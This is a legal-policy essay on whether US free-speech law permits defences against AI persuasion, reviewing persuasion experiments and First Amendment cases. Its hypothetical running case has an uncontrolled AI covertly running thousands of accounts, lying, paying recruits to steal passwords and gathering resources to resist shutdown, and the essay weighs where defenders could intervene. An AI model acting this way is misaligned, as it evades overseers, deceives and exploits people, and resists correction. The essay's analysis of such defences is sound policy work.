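# Free-speech law and defences against AI persuasion in the United States and Europe

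## Chokepoints, AI persuasion and the free-speech tests

Free-speech law limits how far a government may go in stopping people from saying things, hearing them or passing them on. In the United States, it rests mainly on the First Amendment to the Constitution, and courts strike down laws and official acts that breach it. In the European Union, a right to free expression sits beside statutes that require the largest online platforms to assess and reduce certain harms. Both bodies of law developed around human speakers, and AI systems that can persuade people are new to them. The most worrying case is a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developer and users did not intend. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, the economist Tadepalli (2026) warns that an AI might be able to persuade people to act for it before it can do much by itself. Preventing that requires a place to intervene,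 and free-speech law limits which places a government may use.

### Two kinds of defence

A chokepoint defence is a control at one point that an attack must pass through, such as a seller, a platform or a filter on a model's output. A diffuse defence spreads protection across a whole population. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* favours diffuse defences, arguing that a policy of keeping dangerous AI from most people is brittle if it depends on a single chokepoint.

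Biological weapons give the clearest example of a chokepoint. Someone who wants to build a pathogen from its genetic sequence will usually need synthetic DNA, and the firms that make it can check each order against a database of dangerous sequences and refuse a match. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* calls this closing off a key path from AI capabilities to catastrophe. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that such a control works about equally well regardless of how capable the attacker's model is or whether it is open or closed, so long as the dangerous step still requires the physical material. Diffuse defences against the same threat include vaccination and disease surveillance in many hospitals.

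*To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) describes a chokepoint defence inside a power grid, where a model trained on normal readings and built into the control system flags hidden code at a substation before the attack damages equipment. A diffuse defence in cybersecurity relies on millions of people installing software updates.

Against persuasion, deleting a network of fake accounts from a platform is a chokepoint defence, and warning the public is a diffuse one. Warnings seem to help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short notice that such systems can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Their views moved about half as far as those of people who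 read no notice (a reduction of 48%, with a confidence interval from 37% to 60%). The paper has not been peer reviewed. A bare label does less. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* reports an experiment on 1,601 Americans in which written arguments shifted opinion by nearly ten points whether they were labelled as the work of an AI, labelled as the work of a human expert or not labelled at all. Perhaps people need to be told what a source may be trying to do, and not only what it is. The warning that Orchinik and Rand tested helps most when people know they are talking to a machine, so it helps less against an AI that poses as human.

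### Why persuasion is a legal problem

A DNA firm that refuses an order withholds a physical product, and a grid monitor interrupts a machine, so neither has to take a position on an argument. Persuasion is different because it works through speech and its last step is a person's free choice.

AI persuasion works through speech, which brings free-speech law into play. The listener's free choice makes it hard to say where the harm lies, because American courts presume that adults may hear an argument, even a bad one, and make up their own minds. Justice Louis Brandeis gave the classic statement of this view in a 1927 opinion, writing that when there is time for discussion to expose a falsehood, the remedy is more speech. American law has preferred this diffuse defence ever since. A person who acts on an argument is also responsible for the act, so responsibility moves from speaker to listener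 just when the speaker's plan succeeds.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to bypass that scrutiny. Much of the legal argument is about whether a rule can restrict manipulation without also punishing persuasion.

### A running case

Suppose an AI system, acting without its developer's authority, runs several thousand accounts on social networks and messaging services. It starts conversations, keeps friendships going for weeks, and then asks some of its friends for money, a rented server, or a letter to a legislator opposing a bill that would force the system's shutdown. Three variants of this case differ in the methods the system uses.

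- Variant A: everything the AI says is true or is opinion. If someone asks whether it is an AI, it says yes.
- Variant B: the AI poses as human and lies, about who it is and about what the help is for.
- Variant C: the AI pays recruits to commit crimes, such as stealing passwords from an employer.

Parts of this already have precedents. In the 2026 midterm campaign, American candidates used AI agents to text voters, and most states do not require campaigns to disclose this, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. These agents had a lawful sponsor, unlike the AI in variant A, but the messages could look much the same. The closest precedent for variant B is an experiment, later abandoned, in which University of Zurich researchers ran covert AI commenters on Reddit. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the tactics those agents used.

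### How well AI persuades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems against people who persuade professionally or competitively. The team, largely from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, posted the preprint in June 2026 and revised it in November. It reports four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 paid participants. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it with an unseen partner for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

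The human persuaders included world-championship debaters, who chose their issues, prepared in advance, practised for hours and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems still moved opinion about six points more than the debaters did. The gap was about four points after the debaters got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said. Nineteen professional canvassers, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, moved opinion by 6.9 points, which was 5.9 points less than the AI. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group, while the AI increased it by 21 pence.

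Most of the AI's lead seems to come from volume. It sent messages of nearly 300 words almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, coached debaters were as persuasive. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very closely, and more closely than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at spotting false claims. That is a problem for diffuse defences that rely on people's own judgement, and it suggests that variant B would lose little by lying about facts.

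When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, or any effect on a new donation. An earlier study by an overlapping team, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025), found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month, so much of the decay probably comes in the first weeks. The participants were also volunteers paid to give strangers their attention, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily reproduce such conditions outside a survey.

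A field experiment published that same November bears on this doubt. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Attitudes in that group moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. Because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation, Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies. He accepts the laboratory results themselves. His earlier paper, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), found that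 leading models beat standard campaign advertisements in experiments on 19,145 people.

Limited reach is the other obstacle to persuasion. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that three China-linked account networks active before the midterms drew most of their attention from their own members. One firm told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million campaign texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations, a rate of a little more than 1%.

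Kalla's result is a strong reason for calm about an AI trying to swing an election, which would have to move a large share of the public. It is less reassuring about the AI in the running case, which needs only a few helpers. At the campaign firm's rate, a million messages would open about 12,000 conversations, and the sender could spend weeks on the most promising fifty. Averages over a whole sample reveal little about those fifty people. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour, though the conversations that best changed minds were not reliably the ones that got people to act. An AI could plausibly befriend someone over months and then get serious help from them, or even persuade them to commit a crime, but nobody has measured this, in these experiments or elsewhere.

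### The First Amendment tests

A court hearing a free-speech challenge to a defence against this AI will first ask who imposed it, because the First Amendment restrains only state action, meaning conduct attributable to government. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a private non-profit running New York's public-access television channels was not a state actor, so producers it had suspended had no First Amendment claim against it. By the same logic, a social network may delete all the AI's accounts on its own initiative, but a statute ordering the deletion is state action. Informal pressure from officials falls somewhere between, and *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) left much of the law on it unsettled.

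The next question is whether the speech is protected, meaning that government may restrict it only if the restriction passes a First Amendment test. Speech is protected by default, including many false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals. The few, long-standing exceptions include fraud, true threats, incitement to imminent lawless action, and offers to take part in a crime. Variant C is therefore largely unprotected, while Variant A is clearly protected if it counts as speech at all. (Whether an AI's output is anyone's speech is disputed, but even if the AI has no rights, the people reading its messages may have a right to receive them.) Variant B is only partly protected, because a lie that obtains money is fraud, while a lie told to win a friend may not be.

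For protected speech, much depends on whether the government's rule is based on content. A content-based rule applies because of what someone says. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), an Arizona town set different size and time limits for political signs, ideological signs and signs giving directions to an event. The Court treated the code as content-based because an official had to read a sign to know which limit applied. A law against automated accounts discussing AI policy would be content-based. If it barred only accounts that oppose AI regulation, it would also be viewpoint-based, the most suspect form, because it would take a side. A content-neutral rule, such as a limit on how many accounts one operator may run, applies whatever the message.

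Content-based rules normally face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A rule usually fails if a less restrictive one would serve that interest. Few rules pass, but in 2015 the Court upheld Florida's ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money under this test. Content-neutral rules face intermediate scrutiny, under which the government needs an important interest and must not burden much more speech than that interest requires. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), a New York City rule passed this test. It limited volume by requiring all performers at a Central Park bandshell to use the city's sound equipment and technician.

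### Where a defender could act

The AI in the running case depends on a chain of things it does not fully control, and a defender could act at five points along that chain.

| Point | What a defender could do there | Weakness in the running case |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Train it to refuse covert recruitment; filter its output | The AI may be running where no filter operates |
| Developer | Secure the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), watch for stray copies, shut them down | Copies on other people's machines escape its control |
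| Platform | Detect linked accounts, remove them, cap messages to strangers | Each platform sees only its own part of the network |
| Account | Check identity; limit accounts per person | Recruits can lend the AI their own accounts |
| Recruit's act | Block a payment, guard the target, prosecute a crime | In variant A the act is usually lawful |

Only some of these are true chokepoints. Someone making a pathogen has few places to buy DNA, but a persuader who loses one platform can move to another, or to email. User accounts may be the nearest equivalent, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect login and verification checks to limit where a persuasive AI can operate.

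The finding about volume also suggests capping how fast and how long an account may write, regardless of what it says. A cap would take away the AI's measured lead over expert humans, and if a government imposed it, the rule would at least be content-neutral on its face. The AI would still be persuasive, since the slowed version did about as well as a coached debater. Several thousand slow accounts could also still hold several thousand conversations at once.

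The government's legal position is strongest when it targets the recruit's act, because it can punish the theft of a password without judging the conversation that led to it. That may be enough for variant C if the police act in time. In variant A, the recruit who rents a server or writes to a legislator has usually done nothing unlawful, so a defender who waits until then has no legal basis for stopping it.

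## Whether anyone's speech rights cover AI output

When a government punishes a person for making an argument, that person can challenge the punishment in court. If the government shuts down the accounts of the AI in variant A, which tells the truth and admits to being a machine, it is much less clear who could bring a challenge. Legal scholars have defended the claims of the AI, the company that developed it, a user who set it to work, and the people who read its messages.

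Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston who also advises the Center for AI Safety, rejects the first three and gives the fourth only weak protection. The argument of Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, published in 2024, runs as follows:

1. The First Amendment protects speech only if it belongs to someone who holds First Amendment rights.
2. AI systems hold no such rights.
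3. Developers do not communicate their own thoughts through a model's output, and neither do users.
4. A company's speech rights derive from the people who make it up, so it cannot claim speech that none of them could claim.
5. AI output is therefore nobody's protected speech.
6. People still have an interest in hearing the output, and in using it as a tool for their own speech, but a government can restrict those interests more easily than it can restrict speech.

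Salib's critics mostly attack what he says about developers and listeners. His claim about the AI itself is the least disputed.

### The AI

Toni Massaro and Helen Norton argued for free-speech rights for AI speakers in *Siri-ously? Free Speech Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2016). As Salib summarises their argument, a sophisticated AI could add to public debate and help people find the truth, and one capable of desire or emotion might have autonomy that deserved respect. They saw surprisingly few barriers to such rights in existing doctrine.

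Salib replies that Belgians also argue, seek the truth and have autonomy, yet a Belgian in Belgium has no rights under the American Constitution. The Supreme Court restated that rule for foreign citizens abroad in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020). In *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983), where the owners of a talking cat named Blackie were fighting a business-licence rule, a federal appeals court concluded that the cat was not a person under the Bill of Rights. An AI claiming rights of its own would also have to show that it was a person.

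One objection is that corporations have speech rights and are not human either. Salib answers that the reason for protecting corporate speech does not apply to a swarm of AI agents, which has no citizens as members. On Salib's reading, the Supreme Court in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) treated a corporation as an association of citizens, and protected its speech so that those citizens would not lose their rights by incorporating.

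Salib concedes that the group the Constitution protects can change, and that it once excluded Black Americans and women. But including AI systems would raise questions that no earlier extension raised, such as whether each copy of a model gets a vote, or whether a copy could refile a lawsuit that the original had lost. A court is unlikely to take on those questions to protect the AI in the running case.

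### The developer

Developers' claim to speech rights in AI output starts from *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects video games because, like books and films, they communicate ideas. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson applied this kind of reasoning to generative AI in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). According to Salib, they conclude that in many common cases a model's output will be the speech of its creators, and often of the company that owns the model.

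In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) gives a fuller version of the argument that AI output is the developer's expression. A developer selects the training data, sets the objectives of the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, and adds guardrails that rule out some answers. Barthold compares these choices to a newspaper editor's. His best example is the Google image generator that produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024. People blamed Google, and Google changed the system, which Barthold takes as proof that the public already sees such output as the company's expression. He also argues that a human choice anywhere in the process is enough, even if nobody chose the particular output. Jackson Pollock did not know where every drop of paint would land, and the First Amendment still protects his paintings.

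Salib thinks this mistakes what developers are trying to do. The designer of a game about life under a dictatorship tries to keep every scene on message, while the developer of a language model tries to make it able to say almost anything. GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, though probably nobody at OpenAI had anything to say on the subject. In his view, instilling values in a model does not change this. If a mother teaches her child to be kind and the child says she loves an aunt the mother cannot stand, nobody takes this as the mother's opinion. A developer would also have great difficulty making every answer express one message, because a model learns its behaviour from vast quantities of data.

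Each of them is right about a different part of a model's output. When a company trains a model to refuse requests for racist jokes, the refusal carries out a decision that people at the company made, whereas the rootworm answer does not. Salib himself allows that training a model might sometimes be expressive, even if the output is not. Justice Amy Coney Barrett drew a similar line in her concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social-media feeds. She asked whether a company makes any expressive choice when it tells an AI to remove "hateful" posts and leaves the AI to decide what that means. On that approach, the developer's claim is strongest for output it planned and weakest for output that surprises it, such as a misaligned AI's.

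### The user

Cass Sunstein argued in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (2023) that an AI is its user's instrument, so a government that forbids a certain output is regulating the person who asked for it. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson reach a similar conclusion. They treat the output as a tool for speaking and say the First Amendment protects it as fully as it protects the internet.

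Salib sees the user as one side of a conversation. If Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, the haiku is Betty's, including any mistakes about the recipe, and this is still true if Betty is a chatbot. But if Amber reads the poem, likes it and chants it in the street, she adopts it as her own speech, as does a user who posts a political slogan written by a chatbot. Salib accepts that AI can be a tool for the user's own speech in jobs such as proofreading and brainstorming, but he would apply intermediate scrutiny to rules that affect those uses.

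Barthold gives a good reply, though on behalf of readers. If the government stops the model from writing the slogan, the user never gets the chance to adopt it. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made a bookseller liable for obscene books in his shop whether or not he knew what was in them. A bookseller facing that risk would stock fewer books, and the public would have less to read. Salib relies instead on the law of leaks, under which the government may punish an official who leaks secrets even though a newspaper would have had the right to print them. The comparison works for a model that gives out instructions for making weapons, but it is harder to accept for ordinary political argument, which involves no secret.

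An essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2026 proposes a way to decide when a user is speaking. The idea comes from copyright law, which has had to settle when a person counts as the author of something a machine made. In the 1880s the Supreme Court found that a photographer was the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde, because he had posed his subject and chosen the costume and draperies. The Copyright Office now asks how much a person contributed creatively, and how predictably the output followed from that contribution. The essay would have courts ask both things before they treat output as anyone's speech, and it works through four examples:

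| Who uses the AI | What the person contributes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A journalist who drafts an article and has an AI tighten it | The text itself; the changes are predictable | Speech |
| An artist who runs hundreds of prompts and arranges the results | Selection and arrangement | Only the selection and arrangement are speech |
| A campaign operative whose swarm of agents writes and posts thousands of messages | A general goal | Not speech |
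| A site that publishes hundreds of AI articles a day with token human review | Little, unless reviewers make real editorial choices | Presumed not to be speech |

People without much money might give up lawful speech rather than fight over this in court, so the proposal includes a safe harbour. Someone who can produce drafts, chat logs or successive prompts showing a real contribution has a presumption in their favour, and the other side must show that the human role was too remote or a pretence. The presumption is reversed for output at a scale that no person could oversee.

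The test gives a sensible answer for the swarm, but copyright is an imperfect model for speech rights. Someone who fails the Copyright Office's test loses a monopoly over the work but can still publish it, while failing a First Amendment threshold removes most of their protection against a government ban. Unpredictability is also a strange reason to deny protection to speech, since plenty of art depends on it.

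### Telling people from machines

In *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?* (2026), Becca Branum, who works on free expression at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, asks how officials would apply a rule that protects human words but not machine words. She leaves aside whether Salib has the doctrine right. Officials would need to know which words came from a machine, and text rarely reveals that.

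No available tool can settle whether a person or an AI is behind a piece of content. Software that guesses whether an AI wrote a passage is unreliable, and researchers have found that it wrongly flags the work of non-native English speakers disproportionately often. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023 because of low accuracy. Digital records attached to a file can show which programs changed it, but not who stands behind the content. A credential proving that an account belongs to a real person doesn't settle the question either, because that person can post text written entirely by a model. Branum expects that institutions would instead check whether a human is present, which they can do, and would make everyone prove it.

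She worries that courts might allow this. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires adults to prove their age before viewing sexual material online. Because minors have no right to that material, the Court treated the burden on adults as incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny. If AI output had no First Amendment protection either, a state could require everyone to verify their humanity before posting on a large platform and call the burden on human speakers incidental too. A rule aimed at machines would then take away people's ability to speak anonymously, which the Court has long protected.

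The strength of Branum's objection depends on where a government applies the rule. Branum accepts that a law on the conduct of a known chatbot provider doesn't raise this problem, and that a court with evidence can often work out who wrote what. Salib mostly has rules for developers in mind, such as a ban on releasing a model that gave dangerous answers in testing, where nobody doubts the source of the output. The AI in the running case has already left its developer's control and is posting among millions of people, so Branum's objection applies directly. The objection is weaker in variant A, where the AI admits to being an AI when asked. In variant B, where it claims to be human, a government could easily end up checking everybody.

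### The listener

The fourth claim rests on the listener's First Amendment right to receive information, so it does not require a speaker with rights. Courts have long recognised this right, and two Supreme Court cases about foreign communists show how strong it is when the Constitution does not protect the speaker.

In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let the postal service hold back foreign mail it classed as communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, an American, wanted a copy of the *Peking Review*, a Chinese magazine. The government had not banned the magazine, but the Court found that having to ask for it was enough of a burden to violate his First Amendment rights as the addressee.

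American academics invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak at Stanford, but the government refused him a visa under a statute that excluded people who advocated world communism. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Court agreed that the academics had a First Amendment interest in hearing him but upheld his exclusion. Because Congress controls who enters the country, the Court required only that the government have a legitimate and bona fide (genuine) reason.

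Salib builds his weaker standard on *Mandel*. A law that singled out communists would normally face strict scrutiny or worse, and Salib thinks this one survived because only listeners' rights were at stake. Sunstein instead treats the case as a narrow one about immigration. Salib answers with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which the government tried to deport a foreign union organiser who published communist literature. The organiser already lived in the United States, so he had speech rights of his own, and the Court protected him firmly even though this was also an immigration case. Salib also cites *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), in which journalists wanted to interview particular prisoners face to face. The prisoners had no right to give such interviews, and the Court upheld California's refusal because the state had a substantial reason, without asking whether the rule was narrowly tailored.

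These cases suggest that the speaker's status matters, but American courts defer to officials at the border and in prisons for reasons that have little to do with speech. *Lamont* concerned an ordinary adult receiving something at home, which is much closer to a person reading an AI's messages on a phone. Salib explains it as a case about forcing political dissidents to identify themselves to the government. That was part of the harm, but the passage Barthold quotes from the opinion refers to the addressee's right. Barthold is no more thorough about *Mandel*, which weakens his argument and which he dismisses in a footnote as "a wash". A court could reasonably follow either line of cases, but I expect the setting of a private conversation would make it more likely to follow *Lamont*.

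The Knight Institute essay objects that all these cases involved a human speaker. It argues that the right to listen may not apply without one, and cites a court that refused to recognise a right to listen to captive rhesus monkeys. Barthold replies that the Supreme Court has often valued the spread of information for its own sake, apart from any speaker's interest in self-expression, and that a reader can weigh a text without knowing where it came from. Salib agrees with Barthold here. He accepts that people can get the same benefits from an AI's ideas as from a foreign professor's, so he gives listeners some protection.

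### Salib's test for false and deceptive output

The choice of standard matters a great deal for false statements. When a protected speaker says something false about a public figure, the First Amendment bars liability unless the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The Court created this protection because fear of punishment for mistakes would also deter valuable speech. Salib argues that this reason disappears when the speaker has no rights, since the government is free to deter an unprotected speaker. The listener still has an interest in finding the truth, but falsehood does little to serve it.

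Salib would therefore uphold a rule against false or deceptive AI output if the government has a legitimate and genuine reason for it, such as preventing deception. The rule must be even-handed, so it may target false statements but not ones that officials merely dislike. If a court instead saw the output as a tool for human speech, he would apply intermediate scrutiny. The rule would then have to serve a substantial interest, regulate factual accuracy but not opinion, and leave other means of speaking open. Either standard would make variant B much easier to regulate, because the AI's claim to be human is false and the government would not have to prove that it was also fraud.

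The weakness of regulating AI output is that the rules may not be even-handed, because someone in government has to decide what is false. Barthold compares a model under government control to a library whose books the state can rewrite overnight. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, warns that without First Amendment protection for chatbots, a government might ban those that criticise it. Salib's standard would prevent some of this, but he is unsure how much. The statute in *Mandel* disfavoured one ideology and still survived the legal challenge. Salib thinks a court might extend that tolerance to rules on AI output, or might decide that it was specific to the mix of immigration and national security in that case.

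### Who may sue as a listener

A listener who has a right to receive speech still needs standing to sue, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court order would remedy. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court made standing harder for listeners to establish. Two states and several social-media users had sued federal officials over their contacts with platforms about posts on Covid-19 and elections. The plaintiffs complained that their own posts had been removed and that they had lost the chance to read other people's.

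The Court called this theory "startlingly broad", because it would let any user sue over the censorship of anyone whose speech they claimed to want. It said it had recognised an injury to a listener only where the listener had a "concrete, specific connection to the speaker". Its two examples were the academics in *Mandel*, who had invited the man they wanted to hear, and the consumers in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), who bought the prescription drugs whose prices pharmacists could not advertise. The *Murthy* plaintiffs said open debate online was essential to their work as scientists and activists, but they could not point to a particular removal that had harmed them. The states could not name a speaker or topic they had been unable to follow.

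EFF reads the decision as narrowing the right to listen by requiring a plaintiff to at least identify specific acts of censorship that caused harm. Each person's loss looks less specific when the government keeps more people from reading the same thing. According to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), the legal scholar Philip Hamburger finds it perverse that the Court worried about a flood of plaintiffs in a case about the suppression of millions of posts.

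A person cut off from a chatbot is in a better position than the *Murthy* plaintiffs. The chatbot's messages were addressed to that person, who can produce the conversations and say exactly what has stopped. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the government argued during the *Murthy* litigation that the right to receive speech belongs to intended recipients with some connection to the speaker, and a chatbot's user fits that description closely. The remedy is simpler too. In *Murthy*, the platforms might have kept removing posts under their own policies whatever a court told the officials to do. If a court blocks a statute banning a chatbot, the company can turn the chatbot back on.

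In *Murthy*, the Court referred to a listener's connection to "the speaker", but whether a chatbot is a speaker is disputed. The Knight Institute essay reads the case as ruling out any general right to listen to AI, so that individuals would have to show an interest in specific AI content. A regular user could probably meet that requirement. This would establish only standing, and the strength of the right would still depend on whether a court followed *Lamont* or *Mandel*.

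### What courts have held so far

The best-known ruling came in a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, who killed himself at 14 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, an app on which people talk to AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, its founders and Google for wrongful death, negligence and product liability. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. Courthouse News reports that the company cited earlier suits over suicides blamed on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons, and told the court that the medium made no difference.

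Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court for the Middle District of Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case in a ruling that the law firm Akin's summary, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), dates to 21 May 2025. Following Justice Barrett's doubts in *Moody*, she wrote that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and that she was "not prepared" to hold that they are. But the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University reports that she limited this to "this stage" of the case and allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's output. She therefore doubted the speaker's claim but left the listeners' claim open, which is close to Salib's position.

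Critics thought she was wrong on the first point. A commentator at AEI warned that companies would hold back on developing generative AI if she confirmed her view after hearing the evidence and other courts followed her. EFF and Branum's organisation had filed a joint brief in the case, arguing that a chatbot's output can reflect the choices of both its developer and its users. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free-speech advocacy group FIRE, calls her First Amendment analysis cursory and notes that the company had no automatic right to an immediate appeal.

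The case settled in January 2026, leaving only a tentative ruling by one trial judge, which no other court has to follow. Barthold thinks judges made too much of Barrett's concurrence in two more decisions from 2025, one by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit and one by a North Carolina court in a suit against TikTok. Branum wrote in August 2026 that other suits were continuing, alleging that chatbots had contributed to medical crises and violence or had sent sexual material to minors. All of these cases concern known companies and products that people chose to use, so even a clear ruling in one of them would only partly settle the law for an AI that nobody authorised.

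### Variant A

Nobody with First Amendment rights wrote the messages in variant A. The developer did not want them sent and presumably wants the system switched off. Barthold's theory requires only a human choice somewhere along the chain, so it might give the developer a speech claim, but the developer would have little reason to use it. There is also no user who could claim speech rights. The Knight Institute essay would deny protection even to the campaign operative in its example, who gave the swarm a goal.

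A friend who has written to the AI every evening for six weeks has the specific connection that the *Murthy* plaintiffs lacked. That person would probably have standing to challenge a government order that shut the AI's accounts, though someone the AI had not yet contacted probably would not.

Suppose the government orders the removal of every account the AI runs, because it is operating without anyone's authority and collecting money and servers that would help it avoid being shut down. The order easily survives under Salib's standard, because its purpose is legitimate and unrelated to the AI's opinions. Barthold would give the friends a stronger right, but the order applies whatever the AI writes, so the government could ask for intermediate scrutiny. Keeping an uncontrolled system from gathering resources is surely an important interest. A friend might object that the order closes every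 channel to the AI, and the government would answer that people can still make the same arguments. No court has ruled on anything like this, but the government has a good chance of winning under either theory.

On Barthold's view, a law that barred AI accounts from opposing the shutdown bill would almost certainly fail, because it would restrict only one side of the debate. Salib's rule for false output would not justify the law, because everything the AI says in this variant is true or is opinion. Salib is also unsure whether a government may discriminate by viewpoint against a speaker without rights. A milder law might require people to register with an agency before an AI could write to them. That looks a lot like the postcard requirement in *Lamont*, so the government would need a court to share Salib's reading of the case.

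None of these theories lets the government regulate the letter to the legislator. Although the AI may have suggested the letter and drafted every line, a recruit who reads it, agrees with it and sends it has adopted it. Even on Salib's account, it is then the recruit's own speech, as fully protected as any other constituent's letter.

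## Restricting speech because it persuades or manipulates

The letter a recruit sends to a legislator is the recruit's own speech, but the AI's messages that led to it may be easier to restrict. Even if courts reject Salib's argument and protect those messages as fully as a person's, a law may still punish a chatbot's output when the First Amendment doesn't protect its content (Lyons 2026, *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*). To restrict any other output, the government needs a good reason. In the running case, the obvious reason is that the AI is too good at changing minds.

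### Persuasiveness as a reason

American courts do not accept persuasiveness as a reason to restrict speech. In the leading case, *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), pharmacies had sold records of what each doctor prescribed, and drug companies used them to tailor their sales representatives' pitches to doctors. Vermont barred this use of the records unless the doctor agreed, because it thought the pitches were steering doctors towards expensive brand-name drugs. The Supreme Court struck the law down six to three, holding that a state may not silence or burden speech because it finds the speech too persuasive.

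The rule exists because people most want to ban the best arguments against their own position. If officials could restrict speech simply because it was effective, they could suppress a campaign as soon as it began to succeed.

In *Sorrell*, Vermont was trying to weaken messages tailored to individual listeners, and people worry about the same tailoring by AI. So under *Sorrell*, the evidence from Hackenburg and colleagues that an AI is more persuasive than professional canvassers gives a legislature no ground for limiting what an AI may argue. *Sorrell* also complicates capping how fast and how long an account may write. Such a cap ignores content, but a government that defended it by saying that fast, long messages change too many minds would be close to making Vermont's argument. The government would have a better argument if it said that one operator with thousands of accounts crowds out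 everyone else.

A court could limit *Sorrell* to its facts. The listeners in that case were doctors, whom the Court considered sophisticated, and Vermont let other people use the same records to argue against brand-name drugs. The participants in the AI experiments were ordinary adults who were bad at spotting false claims. But courts have rarely accepted that ordinary adults need protection from political argument, and I doubt they would start with a rule this easy to abuse.

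### The exceptions

The main way to avoid strict scrutiny is to restrict only speech in the unprotected categories, which the U.S. Supreme Court described as few and narrow in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026).

The incitement exception to free-speech protection in the United States would rarely cover an AI that slowly talks someone into a crime. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken at a rally about taking revenge on the government. Ohio had convicted him of advocating crime as a means of political reform. The Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), it protected a demonstrator who had said that the crowd would take the street later, because "later" was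 not imminent. If an AI spends six weeks leading a friend towards stealing a password, the slow approach makes it more dangerous, but also means that the theft is rarely imminent.

True threats and defamation cover less of what the AI does. A true threat is a serious expression of an intent to commit violence, and under *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) the state must prove that the speaker at least consciously disregarded the risk that the words would be taken as a threat. The AI in the running case relies on friendship, so this exception would apply only if it started threatening people. Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. If the AI told its friends that the sponsor of the shutdown bill took bribes, the sponsor might have a claim, but dishonest attacks on the bill itself would not defame anyone.

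In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), professional fundraisers told donors that much of their money would go to Vietnam veterans, then kept 85 cents of every dollar. The US Supreme Court allowed Illinois to sue for fraud, but stressed that the state would have to prove that the fundraisers knowingly made a false statement about something important, meant to mislead donors, and did mislead them.

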